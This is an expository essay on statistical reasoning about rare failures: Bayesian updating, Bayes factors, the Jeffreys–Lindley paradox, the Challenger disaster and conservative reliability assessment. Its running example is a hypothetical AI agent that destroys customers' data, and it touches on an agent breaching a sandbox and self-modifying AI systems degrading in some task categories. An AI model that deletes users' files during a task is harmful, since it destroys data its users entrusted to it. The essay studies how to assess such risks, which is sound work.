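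The course gives two more updates for the same plant. One loss of outside power in 9.2 years raises the estimated frequency from 0.036 to 0.049 per year. No generator stops after starting in 146 running hours, which lowers the estimated rate of such stoppages from 0.0012 to 0.0010 per hour. The engineers use the same rule whether or not a failure occurred, and none of the three estimates changes by as much as half.

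Such moderate updates are reasonable because the prior summarizes how other generators of the same kind have behaved. Its effective size is only about 191 demands, although the industry must have started its generators far more often. The prior is presumably this broad because plants differ, so other plants' records are only a partial guide to this one.

### Alexander's case for small updates

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people should generally change their beliefs very little after a single dramatic event, and used the origin of COVID-19 as an example. Suppose someone gives even odds to two theories, one that puts the chance of a laboratory accident causing a pandemic at 33% per decade and another that puts it at 10%. Their forecast for the next decade is about 21%.

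If such a pandemic then occurs, the first theory predicted it 3.3 times as strongly as the second. The odds move from 50:50 to about 76:24, and the new forecast is

0.76 × 33% + 0.24 × 10% ≈ 27.5%.

If the decade passes without one, the forecast falls to about 20%. Alexander concluded that the origin of COVID-19 should make little difference to policy, since anyone who would ban dangerous virology at a risk of 27.5% per decade should also want to ban it at 20%. It is better to estimate in advance how often terrible things are likely to happen, prepare accordingly, and keep to the plan when one happens.

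Alexander's later essay, *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, applies the same reasoning to disasters that have not happened. It considers two theories about the chance that sending a new type of American weapon to Ukraine will provoke a Russian nuclear strike, one putting it at 2% for each new type and the other at zero. Someone who starts at even odds and sees three deliveries pass without a strike should lower the probability of the 2% theory only from 50% to 48.5%. The customer's estimate of the agent's failure rate also changes little, falling from 1.00 to 0.99 per 100,000 after a thousand tasks without a failure.

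The later essay also distinguishes a steady risk from a growing one. Surviving 100, 250 and 500 milligrams of an untested drug does not show that 1,000 milligrams is safe. Alexander applies this to critics who dismissed warnings about the next generation of AI models because similar warnings about smaller models had not come true. The same distinction limits the use of a and b. If customers start giving the agent wider access to their disks, its old record comes from an easier test.

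Alexander allowed several exceptions to the advice about small updates:

- An event may show that the process behind it has changed, as when a group that used to avoid violence takes it up.
- Some events seemed so improbable that even one occurrence demands a large revision.
- Some facts concern how a particular person or thing works, such as a spouse who is unfaithful at the first opportunity.

He also believed that dramatic events matter for politics even when people learn nothing new from them, because they let people who already wanted a change act together.

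The second exception applies to much of the dispute over AI failures. A developer who claims a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is saying that a failure within the first thousand tasks would be very surprising. If people believed the claim mainly on the developer's word, one such failure should change their minds a good deal, and Alexander's argument does not imply otherwise.

### Objections, and where the prior comes from

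The statistician William Briggs, in *How Not To Think Like A Bayesian Rationalist*, accepts Alexander's arithmetic but calls it useless. He argues that before the pandemic, most people asked for the probability of a laboratory leak would have answered "How would I know?", and that this was the rational answer because they had no prior to update.

Briggs also objects to treating the pandemic as one data point. Bayes' theorem requires a fixed hypothesis, but as evidence came in, people changed what they meant by a "lab leak" and dropped some earlier assumptions. Briggs writes polemically and as though the leak were established, although the virus's origin remains disputed. Still, the point about changing hypotheses applies to incident reports. For example, OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-5.6 deletions changed which sessions should count as trials. An analyst who only added 1 to a would have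 missed this, the most useful part of the news. Alexander's first exception allows for such discoveries, but Briggs considers them normal.

A reader commenting under Briggs's post suggested that Alexander should have started from a non-informative prior. *Forecasting accidentally caused pandemics* does roughly that. It counts the 1977 Russian flu, widely blamed on research gone wrong, as one accidental pandemic. It then uses laboratory accidents, the building of high-security laboratories and the number of virology papers, all of which grow at about 2.5% a year, to estimate how much risky research the world has done. The model predicts 1.2 accidental pandemics over ten years and a 56% chance of at least one if COVID-19 was not an accident, or 2.1 and 76% if it was.

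The disputed event raises the expected number by about 75% in this model. The increase is large because the model is based on only one earlier pandemic. In Alexander's example, the forecast is only about 40% higher with the leak than without it.

The post lists the forecast's weaknesses. The forecast assumes a constant risk per unit of research, though safety has probably improved since the 1970s. With only data up to 1977, the same model gives a probability above 90% of two or more accidental pandemics by now. The forecast also assumes that accidents are independent, but a confirmed leak would probably lead to new precautions. A software developer can react even faster. If the developer fixes the agent after the first deletion, the updated estimate applies to a version that is no longer in use.

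Alexander's update is small because the risk is high under both of his theories and differs between them by a factor of only 3.3. However many leaks occurred, his forecast could never go above 33%. A gamma prior with the same mean and spread would have a ≈ 3.5 and b ≈ 16 decades, which is equivalent to having already observed three or four such pandemics over 160 years, longer than scientists have known about viruses.

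A different pair of theories gives a very different answer. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to the 33% theory and 90% to a theory that puts the risk at 0.1% per decade. After one leak, their forecast rises from 3.4% to 32%, more than nine times its initial value.

The argument is therefore strong only when the prior has already been fitted to evidence. Alexander's best example is mass shootings in the United States, of which there have been more than a hundred. With a = 100, one more case can raise the estimated rate by at most 1%, so people who revise their view of the country after each one are making a mistake. The argument is weaker for pandemics caused by research, because the record contains only one or two cases.

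A developer who wants customers to treat one deletion as weak evidence against its claimed failure rate needs a record like the one for shootings. The strong prior in the table corresponds to about 100 failures in ten million relevant trials, which is the amount of testing that *SCARCE* calls for at rates this low. A developer might have that much data for an older version of the agent but not for the one on sale.

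A customer can allow for this by giving each old trial less weight. If a trial of the old version counts for a hundredth as much as a trial of the new one, then a = 100 and b = 10 million shrink to a = 1 and b = 100,000. The estimated rate is still 1 in 100,000, but one failure in 1,000 tasks now nearly doubles it. The weight of a hundredth is a judgment about how similar the two versions are, and customers who choose different weights will disagree about how much the failure should change the estimate.

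## Bayes factors between the claim and a rival rate

Customers with different priors can still agree on how strongly a reported failure favors one particular failure rate over another. The *Bayes factor* measures this. It is the probability of the report if the rival rate is true, divided by its probability if the claimed rate is true.

Some statisticians think that evidence is always a comparison between hypotheses. Harold Jeffreys, who built a system of tests on the Bayes factor in the 1930s, complained that the usual tests considered the probability of the observations under only one hypothesis. *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) collects many of his statements on the subject. In *Weight of Evidence*, I. J. Good used the example of a criminal trial. He could not see how anything mattered to the weight of a piece of evidence except its probability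 if the accused is guilty and its probability if the accused is innocent. A fact that would be very unlikely if the accused were innocent is therefore no evidence of guilt when it would be just as unlikely if the accused were guilty.

The statistician Richard Royall and other *likelihoodists* leave out the prior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, they hold that statisticians should ask only whether evidence favors one hypothesis over another, and only when the likelihoods are completely objective. For two fixed failure rates and a known number of trials, the binomial formula gives the likelihoods, so Bayesians and likelihoodists calculate the same likelihood ratio.

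### The Bayes factor for one failure

Under complete reporting, the probability of exactly one failure is n p (1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing its value at p1 by its value at p0 cancels the n in front:

Bayes factor = (p1/p0) × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^(n−1) ≈ (p1/p0) e^(−n(p1 − p0)).

The failure multiplies the Bayes factor by p1/p0, which is 100 for a rival rate of 1 in 1,000 and a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000. Each successful task is slightly more probable under the claim, so it multiplies the factor by about 0.999.

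| Trials (n), one failure | Expected failures at the rival rate | Bayes factor | Probability of the rival, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 91 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37 | 27% |
| 4,650 | 4.65 | 1 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.005% |

One deletion in 1,000 tasks is fairly strong evidence against the claim, but one deletion in 10,000 tasks favors the claim over a rival rate of 1 in 1,000 by 200 to 1. At the rival rate, an agent would average about ten deletions in 10,000 tasks and would have only about a 1 in 2,200 chance of exactly one. At the claimed rate, that chance is 9%. The deletion itself is still evidence against the claim, but the 9,999 safe tasks are stronger evidence for it.

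Good's example of a loaded die works the same way. Suppose a die is either fair or loaded so that it shows a six a third of the time. A six doubles the odds that it is loaded, and any other number multiplies them by 4/5. One six in four throws leaves the odds almost unchanged, while one six in ten favors the fair die by nearly 4 to 1.

Turing proposed working with the logarithms of Bayes factors, which add instead of multiplying. His unit was the *ban*, a factor of ten. Good considered a tenth of a ban, or *deciban*, about the smallest amount of evidence that people can perceive. The agent's failure adds 20 decibans to the case against the claim, and each safe task subtracts 0.0043. One safe task therefore has an imperceptible effect, but about 4,650 of them cancel the failure.

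A small Bayes factor supports the claim only against the rival rate used to calculate it. After one failure in 10,000 tasks, the best-fitting rate is 1 in 10,000, which makes the report about four times as likely as the claimed rate does. The customer can rule out 1 in 1,000 with some confidence but should still suspect that the developer's figure is too low.

### One p-value, several Bayes factors

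One failure in 5,000 tasks gives a p-value of 0.049, which is enough to reject the claim at the 5% level. But the Bayes factor for a rival rate of 1 in 1,000 over the claimed rate is only 0.71, so the same result slightly favors the claim.

A rival can also be a range of rates. The numerator of the Bayes factor is then the average probability of the report over that range, weighted by how plausible each rate is if the claim is false. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, every number of failures from 0 to n is equally probable, so exactly one failure has probability 1/(n + 1). At the claimed rate the probability is 4.8%, so the Bayes factor is 0.004. It is this low because half of the weight is on failure rates above 50%, at which an agent would have destroyed data thousands of times in 5,000 tasks.

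A more sensible rival spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, so that each tenfold step gets equal weight. The Bayes factor between the claim and this rival is 2.2.

The table compares this result with a much longer run, 16 failures in a million tasks, which has the same p-value.

| Rival | One failure in 5,000 tasks | 16 failures in 1,000,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
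| The best-fitting single rate | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| Even on a log scale, 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 | 2.2 | 0.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.71 | practically 0 |
| Even from 0 to 1 | 0.004 | 0.00005 |
| *p-value* | *0.049* | *0.049* |

As the top row shows, no constant failure rate, and no mixture of such rates, can have a Bayes factor above 7.7 against the claim after one failure in 5,000 tasks. A p-value of 0.049 does not mean odds of about 20 to 1 against the claim. Good gives 1 divided by the p-value as an upper bound on the Bayes factor. That bound is about 20 here, well above the 7.7 that the most favorable rate reaches.

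### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

In the two middle rows and the uniform-range row, the longer run is better for the claim than the shorter one, although both give the same result in a significance test. With the logarithmic range, the shorter run counts against the claim and the longer run counts for it. This is the *Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*. Wagenmakers and Ly state that if the p-value stays fixed, at any value, while the sample grows, the Bayes factor will eventually favor the hypothesis that the test rejects, for nearly any continuous spread of rival values.

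Jeffreys analyzed a case in astronomy where a significance test and a Bayes factor disagreed. In 12,319 observations, a measurement of the orbit of Venus differed from the expected value by 3.5 standard errors, which would happen by chance about 4 times in 10,000. A genuine anomaly would have contradicted Einstein's theory of gravitation. Jeffreys calculated a Bayes factor of about 6 in favor of chance, because so small a deviation in so many observations would be even less likely if the anomaly were real. Dennis Lindley made this conflict famous in 1957. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) shows that with 16,818 observations and even prior odds, a result that is just significant at the 5% level leaves a 95% probability that the hypothesis the test rejects is true.

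This happens because a given p-value represents a smaller discrepancy as the data accumulate. One failure in 5,000 tasks best fits a rate 20 times the claimed one, while 16 failures in a million tasks best fit a rate only 1.6 times as high as claimed. A rival that allows rates up to 1 in 10 puts very little of its weight that close to the claimed rate, and the million tasks rule out almost all the other rates it allows.

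Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, explains that this averaging penalizes a rival for being vague, an effect often called the Ockham factor. The penalty depends on how wide a range the rival covers and does not fade as data accumulate. This surprises people used to Bayesian estimates, where enough data usually outweigh the prior. Robert concludes that someone completely undecided about what the alternative might be should not choose it over a precise hypothesis.

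*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wijayatunga, 2025) attributes the conflict to the difference between statistical and practical significance, and to the use of one exact value where a small range would be acceptable. This fits the agent well, since a customer who was content with 10 deletions in a million tasks would probably accept 16, and a test that rejects the claim on those numbers has found a difference that hardly matters. But the exactness of the claim can't be the whole explanation, because Wagenmakers and Ly show that the paradox also arises when the claim is a narrow range, as long as the rival covers a wider one.

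One frequentist remedy is to demand a smaller p-value when the sample is larger. Egon Pearson, a founder of frequentist testing, called this legitimate in a comment on Lindley's earlier work. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) instead proposes a kind of prior that makes the Bayes factor independent of the sample size. Cousins finds no consensus among statisticians on which resolution is right.

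How much this matters for a single failure depends on the rival rate. Jeffreys told Ronald Fisher, who promoted p-values, that they would disagree about a particular case only "once in a blue moon". With a rival rate of 1 in 1,000, the 5% test and the Bayes factor point in opposite directions only for between about 4,650 and 5,129 tasks. With a rival rate of 1 in 100, they do so for between about 690 and 5,129 tasks.

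### Is the rival arbitrary?

After one failure in 1,000 tasks, the Bayes factor for the rival rate over the claimed rate is 9 if the rival is 1 in 10,000, 37 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 0.046 if it is 1 in 100. A developer could cite only the last comparison and say that the failure supports the company's claim by 22 to 1. This would be correct but very misleading, because hardly anyone had suspected the agent of failing as often as once in 100 tasks.

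A critic can cheat in the other direction by inventing a rival hypothesis after seeing the result. Deborah Mayo's *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) makes this objection with an example that Royall himself discussed. Someone turns over the top card of a shuffled deck and finds the ace of diamonds. That card was certain if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds, but had a 1 in 52 chance in a normal deck, so it favors the trick deck by a factor of 52. Any other card would have favored a trick deck made up of that card by the same factor. Similarly, if the agent's only failure in 1,000 tasks was on task 412, a critic could propose that it was bound to fail on that task and no other. The results would favor this rival over the developer's claim by about 100,000 to 1.

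Royall replied that the objection confuses evidence with belief. The card is strong evidence for that trick deck over a normal one, but people needn't believe in the trick deck, because it was so improbable beforehand. In Bayesian terms, if there are 52 possible trick decks, all equally plausible, the chance of seeing the ace of diamonds given *some* trick deck is 1 in 52, the same as with a normal deck. The card therefore doesn't change the probability of trickery.

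That answer works only for people willing to use priors, which likelihoodists keep out of their measure of evidence. Mayo is also concerned with how often a method misleads people, and that depends on whether the rival was chosen beforehand. Good reports a theorem of Turing's that the average Bayes factor in favor of a wrong hypothesis is 1. Suppose the developer's claim is true and an assessor has chosen the rival of 1 in 1,000 in advance. Over 1,000 tasks, the agent will have a clean record 99% of the time, and the Bayes factor will then be 0.37, mildly in the developer's favor. About 1% of the time there will be a failure, and the factor will be 37 or more, wrongly favoring the rival. These average out to 1. The theorem no longer applies if the assessor may choose the rival afterwards.

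An assessor can usually find a rival rate that has some basis, such as the failure rate of the previous version, an engineer's estimate, or the rate at which a customer would stop using the agent. If several are reasonable, it is better to report the Bayes factor for each than to pick one. Significance tests don't require a rival, but anyone who rejects the claim still has to decide what to believe instead, because, as Robert points out, further inference has to proceed with the alternative.

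### The loss of the Challenger

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. It was the 25th shuttle flight and the first loss. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated, and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, he remarked, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

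Taking the engineers' figure as the rival and each flight as a trial, the Bayes factor for one loss in 25 flights is

(0.01/0.00001) × (0.99/0.99999)^24 ≈ 786.

Someone who was 99% sure that the managers were right should have ended up 89% sure that the engineers were. A customer who starts out 99% sure of the AI developer's figure should end up only 27% sure of the rival rate after one failure in 1,000 tasks. The managers' figure implied 0.00025 expected losses in 25 flights, whereas the developer's figure implies 0.01 expected failures in 1,000 tasks.

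The choice of rival matters much less here than it did for one failure in 5,000 tasks. The Bayes factor rises to about 1,500 if the rival is the best-fitting rate, 1 in 25, and is still 154 if the rival spreads its probability evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. The loss is therefore strong evidence against the managers' figure under any reasonable choice of rival. It is only weak evidence about whether the true rate was nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 25, because it favors the higher rate by less than 2 to 1.

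The engineers' figure also had a basis independent of the accident. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets.

NASA had argued from its record of successful flights, but the 24 safe flights before the accident together favored the managers' figure over the engineers' by a factor of only 1.27. Those flights also included warnings that a count of losses leaves out. On several of them, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the rocket joints. Officials noted that the erosion had gone only a third as deep as needed for a seal to fail, and called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers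 had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion showed that the engineers did not fully understand the joint. An assessor of the AI agent would likewise want to know how often it had begun to delete the wrong folder and then stopped.

### When the argument for a low rate is wrong

The safety factor was part of a bad argument that the shuttle was safe. Any claim of a very low failure rate also depends on an argument, because nobody can measure such a rate directly. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3 billion trials without a failure to support a claimed rate of 1 in a billion by testing alone.

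Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to make of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, the report gives the chance of the catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. With X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the chance that a reader needs is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

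Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has 1 chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and the catastrophe has 1 chance in 1,000 of happening if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the likely explanation would be a flaw in the argument.

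Flaws on this scale are common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and most retractions result from honest mistakes. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. The paper divides the possible errors into errors in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, and in the calculation. For an AI agent, a model error might be assuming that test tasks resemble customers' tasks, and a calculation error might be a script that fails to count some deletions.

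Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed argument can overestimate a risk as easily as underestimate it, but almost any alternative to a claimed rate of one in a billion is higher. Particle physics provides the extreme case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a disaster caused by black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning must be far greater than that. The forum post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes the same point about an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, where most of the remaining doubt should be about the model.

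Now suppose a developer claims that its agent destroys data in 1 task out of a billion. A customer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument for this figure is flawed and that the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The customer's own estimate before any failure is then about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possible flaw. One failure in 1,000 tasks has a Bayes factor of

(0.001/0.000000001) × e^(−1) ≈ 368,000,

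and multiplying this by prior odds of 1 to 99 gives odds of about 3,700 to 1 that the argument is flawed.

If the claimed rate is 1 in 100,000 and the customer starts with the same 1% doubt, the claim remains more probable than its rival after the same failure. If a developer claims a lower rate without better grounds, one failure can discredit the claim. Safe use changes the customer's belief much less than a failure does. Completing 1,000 tasks without a failure would lower the customer's probability of a flaw only from 1% to 0.4%.

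The customer should also consider more than one way the argument could be wrong. If the single failure came in 20,000 tasks, the Bayes factor would favor a rate of 1 in a billion over 1 in 1,000 by about 500 to 1, even though the result would be extremely improbable under either rate. Jeffreys expected that in such cases "some third alternative may suggest itself", and here a rate near 1 in 20,000 is the obvious one.

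Independent arguments for the same figure help, as Ord and colleagues point out, because they would all have to be flawed. If two such arguments each had a 1% chance of a flaw, the odds in favor of both being flawed after one failure in 1,000 tasks would be about 37 to 1, compared with 3,700 to 1 for a single argument. The failure would still make a flaw more likely than not unless the customer had initially put its probability below about 1 in 368,000.

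## Cautious assessment with a partly known prior

The Bayesian calculations so far need either a complete prior or a short list of candidate failure rates. People who assess safety-critical software, such as the shutdown systems of nuclear reactors, often doubt that anyone can supply either. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that people judge probabilities well when they make many forecasts and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. But an expert in critical software has seen few comparable products, and the reliable ones have failed too rarely for anyone to learn their true failure rates.

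Such an expert may still be able to defend a few statements based on similar projects, for example "I am 80% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000". Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that turning these statements into a complete distribution adds unjustified assumptions, which can determine the answer when there are few failures. The customer's gamma prior had this problem, since it gave almost no probability to rates of 1 in 1,000 or higher.

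In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor makes only the statements about the prior that they can defend. They then take every prior consistent with those statements, update each one on the evidence, and report the worst result.

### Finding the worst case

Suppose the customer can defend only three of the probabilities that the gamma prior implies.

| Failure rate | Probability |
|---|---|
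| 0 to 1 in a million | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 53.7% |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | 36.8% |

The agent then fails once in 1,000 tasks, and the customer wants to know the chance that it will get through the next 1,000 without destroying anything. Infinitely many priors fit the table. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, prove that it is enough to check priors that put each interval's whole probability on a single rate. If an interval has probability w and its chosen rate is r, the chance of no failure in the next m trials is

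Σ w r (1 − r)^(n−1+m) ÷ Σ w r (1 − r)^(n−1),

where both sums run over the three intervals. The worst case is the choice of three rates that makes this as small as possible.

1. In the lowest interval, the worst rate is exactly zero. An agent with a zero failure rate could not have failed, so the failure wipes out this 9.5% of belief in a very safe agent.
2. In the middle interval, the worst rate is at one of the two ends. Here it is 1 in a million, because a failure is about ten times less probable at that rate than at 1 in 100,000, so less of this belief in a fairly safe agent survives.
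3. In the top interval, the worst rate is a compromise. A rate close to 1 would make future failures certain, but the 999 successes rule it out. A rate just above 1 in 100,000 fits the successes but gives a good forecast. The worst choice is about 1 in 240.

With these three rates, the chance of getting through the next 1,000 tasks is 3.7%. The full gamma prior gives 98%.

| | Full gamma prior | Worst case from three probabilities |
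|---|---|---|
| Chance of 1,000 clean tasks, before any use | 99.0% | 62.7% |
| The same chance after one failure in 1,000 tasks | 98.0% | 3.7% |
| Clean tasks needed to raise it to 99.5%, with no failures | 99,000 | about 278,000 |
| Total tasks needed to raise it to 99.5%, with one failure | about 298,500 | no number is enough |

Both columns use the same three probabilities and the same evidence. They differ because the gamma prior also specifies how belief is spread within each interval. In the top interval, it puts almost all of the belief close to 1 in 100,000. A customer needs grounds for that assumption to justify the 98%.

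### The cost in extra testing

Salako and Muhammad compare their method with a uniform prior over all failure rates from 0 to 1. The target is a 99% chance that a protection system will handle its next 46 demands. A demand is a trial in which the system has to act. Their cautious assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals of the failure rate, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

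| Total demands needed | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 4,602 | 9,229 |
| Worst case | 40,440 | 62,567 |

The first failure adds about 4,600 demands under the uniform prior and about 22,000 in the worst case. More data narrows the relative gap slowly. With nine failures, the totals are 46,239 and 256,362 demands, so the cautious assessor still needs more than five times as many.

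If the upper boundary is 1 in 10,000 instead, the paper gives 46,861 demands with no failures and 52,320 with one. The second figure is too low, because the paper's theorem requires about 61,100. Putting the middle interval's probability at 1 in 10,000 gives a chance of about 98.9% after 52,320 demands, just short of the target.

### When no later record is long enough

After one failure, the customer with three probabilities can never reach 99.5%, because the failure removes the lowest interval from the calculation. As successes accumulate, they rule out the high rates and leave only the middle interval. The worst case then places all of its probability at the upper end of that interval, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which limits the chance of 1,000 clean tasks to 99.0% however much more evidence arrives. With no failures, the lowest interval would still count, and the limit would be 99.9%.

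If the upper end of the middle interval is y, the worst-case chance of m clean trials after a failure is at most (1 − y)^m. So a customer who wants that chance to be 99.5% for 1,000 tasks needs a middle interval that ends below about 1 in 200,000.

Customers who can justify less about the failure rate are in a worse position. Suppose a customer can justify only 99% confidence that the rate is at or below 1 in 100,000. This allows for 99% belief in a rate of zero and 1% belief in a rate close to 1. A single failure rules out the zero rate, so the worst-case chance of any future success is then 0, even after a million successes. Salako and Muhammad call it misguided to dismiss this result as too conservative, because it shows how little the customer's statement ruled out. To avoid this result, the customer needs evidence that the agent is very reliable but not perfect.

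Zhao and colleagues supply that evidence as a floor on the failure rate. A self-driving car, for instance, cannot have a fatal accident rate of zero because tyres can burst. If the customer who is 99% sure of the claim can also rule out rates below 1 in a million, the worst-case probability that the claim is true is 21% after one failure in 1,000 tasks. With a floor of 1 in a billion, it is 0.03%. The floor matters because a failure is extremely improbable at the lowest rates, so observing one removes almost all the belief placed there. A customer would struggle to say which floor is right for an AI agent.

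### Software that may have no faults

For some software, a failure rate of exactly zero is a serious possibility. A short program that engineers have checked by mathematical proof may contain no fault that could cause the failure in question. Strigini and Povyakalo show that a probability of *fault-freeness* is very useful as long as no failure has been observed. If an assessor starts with a 50% probability of fault-freeness and the software then runs for some period without failing, the chance that it will run without failure for another period of the same length is at least 83%, whatever the rest of the prior looks like. If the assessor starts with 90%, the chance is at least 97%.

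One failure permanently reduces the probability that the software is fault-free to zero, since fault-free software cannot fail. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the software is fault-free. With a long failure-free record, the worst-case forecast approaches 100%, but after one failure it can never rise above 90.5%.

A language model that chooses its actions partly at random is unlikely to be fault-free, but a barrier around it could plausibly be. Zhao and colleagues make this distinction for self-driving cars, where engineers cannot prove the machine-learning parts correct but may be able to verify a simple subsystem that stops the car. Similarly, a developer might have good reason to believe that a sandbox makes it impossible for the agent to delete protected folders. If the agent deletes one from inside the sandbox, that argument has failed,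 and the customer must rely on what is known about the agent itself.

### A prior that nobody holds

Nobody holds the worst-case prior in the running example, which puts 36.8% of belief on a failure rate of about 1 in 240 and none on the rates around it. The assessor could not have written it down beforehand, because the worst rates depend on the number of successes and on the question asked. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a prior that looks very pessimistic can lead to optimistic conclusions. For example, if an assessor believes that a program either is perfect or fails on every trial, a single success "proves" it perfect.

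Salako and Muhammad accept that the assessor's beliefs are the few statements at the start, not these priors. In a later paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), they add that the assessor need not hold the worst-case prior but could have held it, since it is consistent with everything the assessor could defend. Someone who did hold it would be justified in doubting the software.

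This is a good reason to use the method to check claims of safety. If even the worst case is acceptable, nobody needs to argue about the prior. But the worst case is not a forecast, and a customer who planned for a 96% chance of data loss in the next 1,000 tasks would be misusing it. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, points out that when software falls short of its target, either the software is too unreliable or the estimate is too conservative, and the method cannot tell which. The 3.7% shows that the customer's three statements and one failure in 1,000 tasks do not establish that the agent is safe, but they do not establish that it is dangerous either.

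Popov also found that assumptions meant to be conservative can produce optimistic results once failures occur, if the model leaves out how the system is built. In response, the 2026 paper states that the guarantee covers only priors that use the same evidence and the same statistical model, and gives an example in which leaving out a detail of the failure makes a "cautious" assessment far too lenient. A monitor in a self-driving car can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the log records only "one failure", a cautious assessor can regain confidence after enough successes. If the assessor knows which type occurred but has a floor only for the total failure rate, no number of successes is enough. This is because the assessor could have believed that a good monitor never fails in that way, and the failure would then rule out a good monitor. With a separate floor for each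 type, the assessor can regain confidence, but in one case this takes about 10^13 further decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as when the type is unknown.

### Whether the old record counts after a fix

All of these calculations assume the software stays the same, but a developer will usually try to fix a fault that has destroyed somebody's data. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses a nuclear reactor's protection system that had to show, with 99% confidence, a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Under a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. If the system failed during the test, its owner would have to repair it and test again.

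One proposal was to treat the repaired system as new and repeat the same test. This discards the failure along with the earlier successes, so it is less strict than it seems. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing on each attempt, so it will eventually pass if its owner may restart the test as often as necessary.

Littlewood and Wright instead keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing. The table shows how many further failure-free demands each rule requires. The last column uses the other target, a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands without failure.

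| Demand on which the system failed | Discard the old record | Keep it (rate below 1 in 1,000) | Keep it (next 46 demands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Keeping the record is always stricter for a target stated as a forecast, but for one stated as a limit on the failure rate, it is stricter only if the failure came within the first 2,032 demands. Littlewood and Wright prefer the forecast, partly for this reason and partly because users want to know how the system will perform.

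They defend the assumption of no improvement by arguing that some software faults cause failures extremely rarely, so removing one may hardly change the overall rate. They admit that a repair can instead introduce a new and much worse fault, which their model does not allow for.

Both errors matter for an AI agent patched after an incident. Supporting the claimed rate at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 clean tasks, or 474,000 in total with one failure. Suppose the agent deletes a customer's files on task 250,000 and the developer then patches it. The patched agent needs 300,000 clean tasks if the assessor discards the earlier record, but only 224,000 if the assessor keeps it. Taken alone, those 224,000 tasks would only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 75,000 for the patched version, so if the patch may have made things worse, the assessor should ask for the larger number. If the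 failure had come on task 1,000, keeping the record would give the larger number, 473,000.

A developer can legitimately count the old successes and drop the failure only by showing that the patch removed the cause of the failure and affected nothing else. A developer who merely assumes that the patch fixed the failure might also be tempted to drop it, and would then seem to need only about 50,000 more clean tasks.

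That is easier to show for a new barrier around the model than for retraining, which can change the model's behaviour on any task. *TAME* (2026), a paper on AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves, tested rules that accept a modification only if it is certified not to lower the average score. None of the 608,743 accepted modifications lowered the true average, but without a further check against a fixed reference point, the score in some task category still fell by as much as 0.60. A patched agent could likewise improve on average but get worse at protecting files.

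*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticizes the choice between keeping all of the old record and keeping none. Its method asks the assessor for the probability that the new situation is no worse than the old one, then takes the worst case over all priors consistent with that answer. In the paper's example, a self-driving car has operated in winter, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then count as about 120 summer ones, and additional winter driving adds less and less. The example doesn't include any failures, and the paper leaves changes to the software itself for future work.

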